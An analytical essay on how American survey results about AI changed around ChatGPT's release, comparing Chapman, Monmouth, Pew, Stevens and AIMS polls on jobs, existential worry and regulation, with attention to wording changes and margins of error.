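In spring 2024, 46.8% of respondents were afraid of "AI replacing people in the workforce", according to Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2024* (2024). That is 15 points above the 2023 result for computers replacing people, a far larger difference than sampling error could explain.

Part of the jump was a general recovery from the low results of 2023. Fear of cyber-terrorism rose by 9 points in the same year and fear of identity theft by 8. A comparison with 2022 avoids this dip. Between 2022 and 2024, fear on the jobs question rose by 19.2 points, while 80 other fears on both lists rose by an average of 1.5. (This average leaves out unemployment, college debt and rent or mortgage payments, the three questions with a "Doesn't apply to me" answer in 2022.) The next largest rise was 10.3 points, for illegal immigration. A general increase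 in fear therefore explains almost none of the two-year rise.

The remaining 18 points or so combine the effect of the new wording with any change in opinion. "Computers" can mean machines that offices have used for decades, which someone already worried about AI in 2022 might not have feared. By 2024, "AI" would have brought to mind ChatGPT and two years of news coverage. Some people could have answered differently in 2024 without changing their view of either technology, while others may have become more afraid because of what they had seen AI do. Both would raise the result, and the published figures don't separate them.

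Chapman could have separated them by giving half of its respondents the old wording and half the new, much as Zhang and Dafoe did with AI and robots. It has used this method on other subjects, including in 2025, when it randomly assigned respondents one of two questions about political violence. But it replaced the old wording of the jobs question with the new one.

Another question is a rough check because its wording stayed the same. Fear of "technology that I don't understand" rose from 18.7% in 2022 to 22.2% in 2024 and 25.9% in 2025. The 7-point rise is larger than its margin of error of 4 to 5 points. This supports the idea that unease about technology grew after ChatGPT's release, though by much less than answers to the jobs question suggest. But the question doesn't mention AI, and people who understand AI reasonably well might fear its effect on their jobs without counting it as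 technology they don't understand. The same fear had also reached 21.7% in 2019, so part of the later rise was a return to the earlier level.

The 2025 result for jobs, 49.2%, was 2.4 points higher than in 2024, well within the margin of error for a difference between the two waves. Chapman's own comparison of the two years omits the 2024 figure for jobs. This is probably a clerical error rather than a sign that the question had changed again, because the comparison also omits the 2024 figure for a collapse of the electrical grid, a fear that was on both lists. Because both lists use the word "AI", 2024 can serve as a baseline for later waves, though it came more than a year after ChatGPT.

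## Questions asked both before and after ChatGPT: Monmouth and Pew

Chapman changed the wording of its jobs question in 2024, but Monmouth University and the Pew Research Center kept their main questions nearly the same before and after ChatGPT's release. Monmouth polled Americans about AI in 2015 and again in January 2023. Pew has asked one question about AI in daily life six times since November 2021. The results seem at first to conflict, because most opinions in Monmouth's polls barely changed over eight years, while Pew recorded a 14-point rise in concern in less than eight months.

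### Monmouth's telephone polls of 2015 and 2023

Monmouth University polled 1,005 adults by telephone between 30 March and 2 April 2015. It asked 805 adults most of the same questions, again by telephone, between 26 and 30 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release.

| Answer | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI would do society more harm than good | 42% | 41% |
| AI would do society more good than harm | 11% | 9% |
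| Thinking machines will hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% |
| Thinking machines will hurt quality of life | 54% | 56% |
| Very or somewhat worried about a threat to human existence | 44% | 55% |
| Very worried about a threat to human existence | 16% | 25% |
| Have heard or read "a lot" about recent developments in AI | 12% | 35% |

The polling firm Cambridge Reports had already asked the question about harm and good in 1987, when 39% expected more harm, 29% equal amounts and 20% more good. The other 12% gave none of these answers, compared with 3% or 4% in Monmouth's polls. Among people who chose one of the three, the share expecting more harm was 44% in 1987, 44% in 2015 and 43% in 2023. The share expecting more good fell from 23% to 9% over the same period, and the share expecting equal amounts rose by about as much. Monmouth described the public as more pessimistic than a generation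 earlier, although the share expecting more harm had not grown.

The wording of this question may have limited ChatGPT's effect on the answers. It asks what would happen "if computer scientists really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence". In January 2023, 60% of respondents had heard of products such as ChatGPT, and some of them may have thought that such computers already existed, while others were presumably still picturing a future machine.

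### The rise in worry about human existence

Worry that AI could threaten the existence of the human race rose by 11 points between Monmouth's 2015 and 2023 polls. Combining the published margins of error gives a margin of 6.5 points on that rise, but this is probably too small, because the 2023 margin of 5.7 points accounts for weighting and sample design and the 2015 margin of 3.1 points does not. The 2023 margin is about 1.65 times the margin for a simple random sample of 805 people. If the same factor applies to the 2015 poll, its margin was about 5.1 points, and the margin on the rise is 7.7 points. The rise would then be between 3 and 19 points, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

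Most of the change was at the ends of the scale. The share answering "very worried" rose 9 points, while the share answering "not at all worried" fell 11 points, from 27% to 16%.

Monmouth's question measures worry, but the result is often quoted as if it measured belief. *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) summarized it as 55% saying that AI "could eventually pose an existential threat". Someone who is "not too worried" may still think the threat possible. *Poll shows overwhelming concern about risks from AI*, published later in 2023 by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group, did report belief, with 76% of voters thinking that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Quinnipiac came closer to Monmouth's question in September 2026 by asking how concerned people were that future AI systems could "potentially threaten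 human survival". *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that 73% were very or somewhat concerned, 18 points above Monmouth's last figure. Some of the gap is probably a real increase, but the different wording makes it impossible to say how much.

The order of the questions weakens even Monmouth's own comparison. The 2023 interviewers first asked about harm to society, jobs and quality of life, and those results hardly changed from 2015. They then asked new questions about ChatGPT, news articles written by AI and students cheating on schoolwork. Right before the question on human existence, they asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs. That question may have made respondents more willing to call AI dangerous. The 2015 release shows no such questions.

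Question order can't have affected all the answers equally, because the questions about particular uses of AI also came after the new material and most of those results moved little. Support for using AI in coal mining and similar risky jobs went from 76% to 75%, and for robotic nurses from 31% to 33%. The exception was military drones that choose which buildings to attack, where the share calling them a bad idea rose from 54% to 63%, slightly more than the margin of error. The two clearest changes of opinion in Monmouth's data both concern machines that might kill people.

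### Why Monmouth's polls cannot date the change

Worry that AI threatens human existence could have risen at any time in the eight years between the polls. It could also have risen and then partly fallen, as worry about computers taking jobs did in Chapman's surveys between 2016 and 2020/21. Monmouth has no data from 2021 or 2022 to show where opinion stood just before ChatGPT.

Greater awareness does not seem to explain the rise in worry, although the share who had heard a lot about AI nearly tripled. In 2015, worry was almost the same among people who had heard a lot (44%), a little (42%) or nothing (47%). If each group's level of worry had stayed the same while people moved between groups, the 2023 result would have been about 43%. Monmouth also found similar levels of worry in 2023 among people who had followed AI closely and those who hadn't. Adults under 35 had the largest gain in awareness,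 from 12% to 45%, and apparently the smallest gain in worry, from 42% to 46%, though the samples of young people were small and have wide margins of error.

Monmouth's second poll also came before GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement, so its 55% figure predates any effect they had on public opinion. The figure is better used as a late baseline than as a measure of the 2023 shift, most of which came afterward.

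### Pew's question about AI in daily life

Pew's question asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Pew Research Center gives the full series in its June 2026 topline:

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
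| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

According to a footnote in the topline, the 2021 question was worded slightly differently, with "artificial intelligence computer programs" where later versions have "artificial intelligence (AI)". This complicates comparisons because 2021 is the only reading from before ChatGPT. The December 2022 survey began 12 days after the release, so it isn't strictly a baseline. Still, the two readings support each other. If the words "computer programs" had made AI sound much tamer, dropping them should have raised concern, and it rose by only one point. The new wording could have raised concern while opinion moved the other way, but it would be quite a coincidence for the two effects to nearly cancel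 out.

The comparison between December 2022 and August 2023 is much cleaner. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) shows that both times, respondents read the same definition of AI and had just answered the same question about how much they had heard of it. The later readings are a little less comparable because the 2026 topline prints the question without the definition and Pew now interviews some panelists by telephone.

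The 14-point rise is too large to be due to chance. Each survey had about 11,000 respondents and a margin of error of 1.4 points, so the margin on the difference is about 2 points. A change in who responded can't explain the rise either, because most respondents took both surveys. Pew invited every active member of its panel each time, and Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2023) shows that only 571 of the 12,932 people invited in August had joined that year. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, also from Pew, reports that 11,004 of the 12,448 people invited the previous December responded. Even if everyone who skipped the first survey answered the second, about 9,200 people must have taken both, and many of them changed their answers.

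Americans did not necessarily become much more worried. Respondents weigh two feelings against each other, so a person whose excitement faded would move into the "more concerned" group without any new fears. The "equally concerned and excited" group shrank by 10 points and the "more excited" group by 5, which suggests that many people changed their views only slightly. Roser observes that concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. The ratio grew partly because the excited group halved, so it makes the change look larger than it was.

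### The plateau after August 2023

The national figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since August 2023. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* shows that it has been stable partly because changes in different age groups offset each other.

| Age | More concerned, December 2022 | August 2023 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
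| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% |

Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group between the first survey, in December 2022, and the second, in 2023. It has since risen another 13 points among the youngest adults but fallen 12 among people aged 50 to 64, leaving them only 4 points above their December 2022 level.

The June figure appears to be Pew's latest. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) was published on 29 October 2026, but its results come from the same June survey. Roser's comparison of American polls, dated 16 November, also uses the June figure as Pew's latest.

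### What might have caused the rise

Pew has no reading between 18 December 2022 and 31 July 2023. That gap includes ChatGPT's spread, the release of GPT-4, the pause letter, the extinction statement and months of news coverage. The series therefore cannot separate their effects, though it can rule out some simpler explanations.

A general rise in anxiety is unlikely, because most of the fears that Chapman tracked fell in the spring of 2023. Direct experience of ChatGPT is also unlikely to account for most of the 14-point rise. In July 2023, Pew Research Center (2023) found that 24% of those who had heard of ChatGPT had used it, so fewer than a quarter of all adults had. More than half of these users would have had to become mostly concerned for their experience alone to produce the rise.

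Hearing about AI is a better candidate. The share who had heard a lot grew from 26% to 33%, but this group was the least concerned in December, so its growth alone would have slightly lowered the national figure. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* shows that concern rose within groups, from 31% to 47% among people who had heard a lot and by 19 points, to 58%, among those who had heard a little. The published percentages imply that it did not rise among the tenth of adults who had heard nothing, although rounding makes that estimate very rough. This pattern is consistent with people responding to what they heard in 2023, and with the content mattering more than the amount.

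Daniel Castro, a technology policy analyst quoted by TechNewsWorld, argued that concern was increasing because "what people consider to be AI is new". On this view, respondents in 2021 had very different technologies in mind. That is plausible, and Pew's definition of AI would not have prevented it, since the definition mentions recognizing speech and pictures but not writing. If Castro is right, some people may have answered differently in 2023 without changing their minds about any particular technology. But their feelings about "AI", which Pew set out to measure, would still have changed.

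### Two other series that narrow the dates

Two other surveys were taken in the spring of 2023, in the gap between Pew's. In Morning Consult's 2021 poll for the Stevens Institute of Technology, 48% of adults saw more positives than negatives in greater AI adoption, and 29% saw more negatives. By 25 to 27 April 2023, the share seeing more positives had fallen to 38%, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Stevens TechPulse Report reveals increased pessimism about AI's impact on everyday life* (2023). That is a fall of 10 percentage points, or about a fifth, though the release calls it "10 percent less likely". The margin of error on the difference is about 3 points.

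The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research group, runs a survey called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) compared its waves of November–December 2021 and April–May 2023. The share agreeing that AI may harm "me personally" rose from 50.7% to 58.7%. The share agreeing that it may harm people in the United States rose from 64.5% to 70.4%, and the share agreeing that it may harm future generations rose from 69.2% to 74.7%. Each wave had somewhat over 1,000 respondents, so the margin of error on these differences is about 4 points, which the two smaller rises only just exceed.

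Changes in who takes part could also affect AIMS more than Pew, because AIMS draws on several commercial panels. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that when two samples answered the 2024 questionnaire at about the same time, 66% of one and 57% of the other supported a ban on sentient AI. Both samples were meant to represent the country, yet the 9-point gap between them is larger than any of the three changes from 2021 to 2023. The researchers advise caution about the trends.

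Taken with Pew's flat result up to December 2022, both surveys suggest that opinion had begun to turn by late April or May 2023. If so, the extinction statement of 30 May cannot have started the shift, though it may have added to it. This inference assumes that answers to Pew's question and the others move together, but answers to different questions about AI don't always do so. In the Stevens series, the share who thought it likely that humans won't be able to control AI was 51% in 2021 and 50% in 2023, while the overall balance of positives and negatives worsened.

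Some of the Stevens results rose only after April 2023. The changes listed in Morning Consult's *TechPulse 2024* (2024) imply that 71% expected individuals to misuse AI in 2021, 68% in April 2023 and 78% in February 2024. The share naming "concern" as their strongest feeling about AI rose by 10 points between the last two polls, to 35%. Much of this increase could have come between May and July 2023, which would be consistent with Pew's plateau from August, or in the autumn. The 2023 shift probably had no single date, and its apparent timing depends partly on which question a pollster asked.

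### Careful management in 2018 and a federal agency in 2023

In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 82% of Americans agreed that AI and/or robots require careful management. In January 2023, 55% told Monmouth that they favored a federal agency to regulate AI in the way the FDA regulates drugs and medical devices. The 27-point gap is not evidence that support for regulation fell as concern about AI rose, because a person could agree that AI requires careful management and still oppose such an agency.

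Monmouth's question proposes a federal agency, which 41% opposed, whereas the careful-management statement proposes no policy. Many of those opponents may have objected to the federal government more than to careful management. Zhang and Dafoe had found little confidence in the federal government to manage AI, and in 2023 support for the agency was 70% among Democrats and 36% among Republicans.

The pattern by age differs too. Older people in Zhang and Dafoe's survey were far more likely than younger ones to call it very important that companies and governments manage the problems AI might cause. In Monmouth's poll, younger people were more supportive of a federal agency, with 76% of adults under 35 in favor, compared with just under half of everyone else. It is much more likely that the questions measured different things than that the generations switched views in under five years.

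A similar comparison suggests an equally large change in the opposite direction. Voters supported a federal agency by more than three to one in the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's poll later in 2023, compared with about four to three in Monmouth's. If the first pair of figures showed a collapse in support, this pair would show a recovery within the year.
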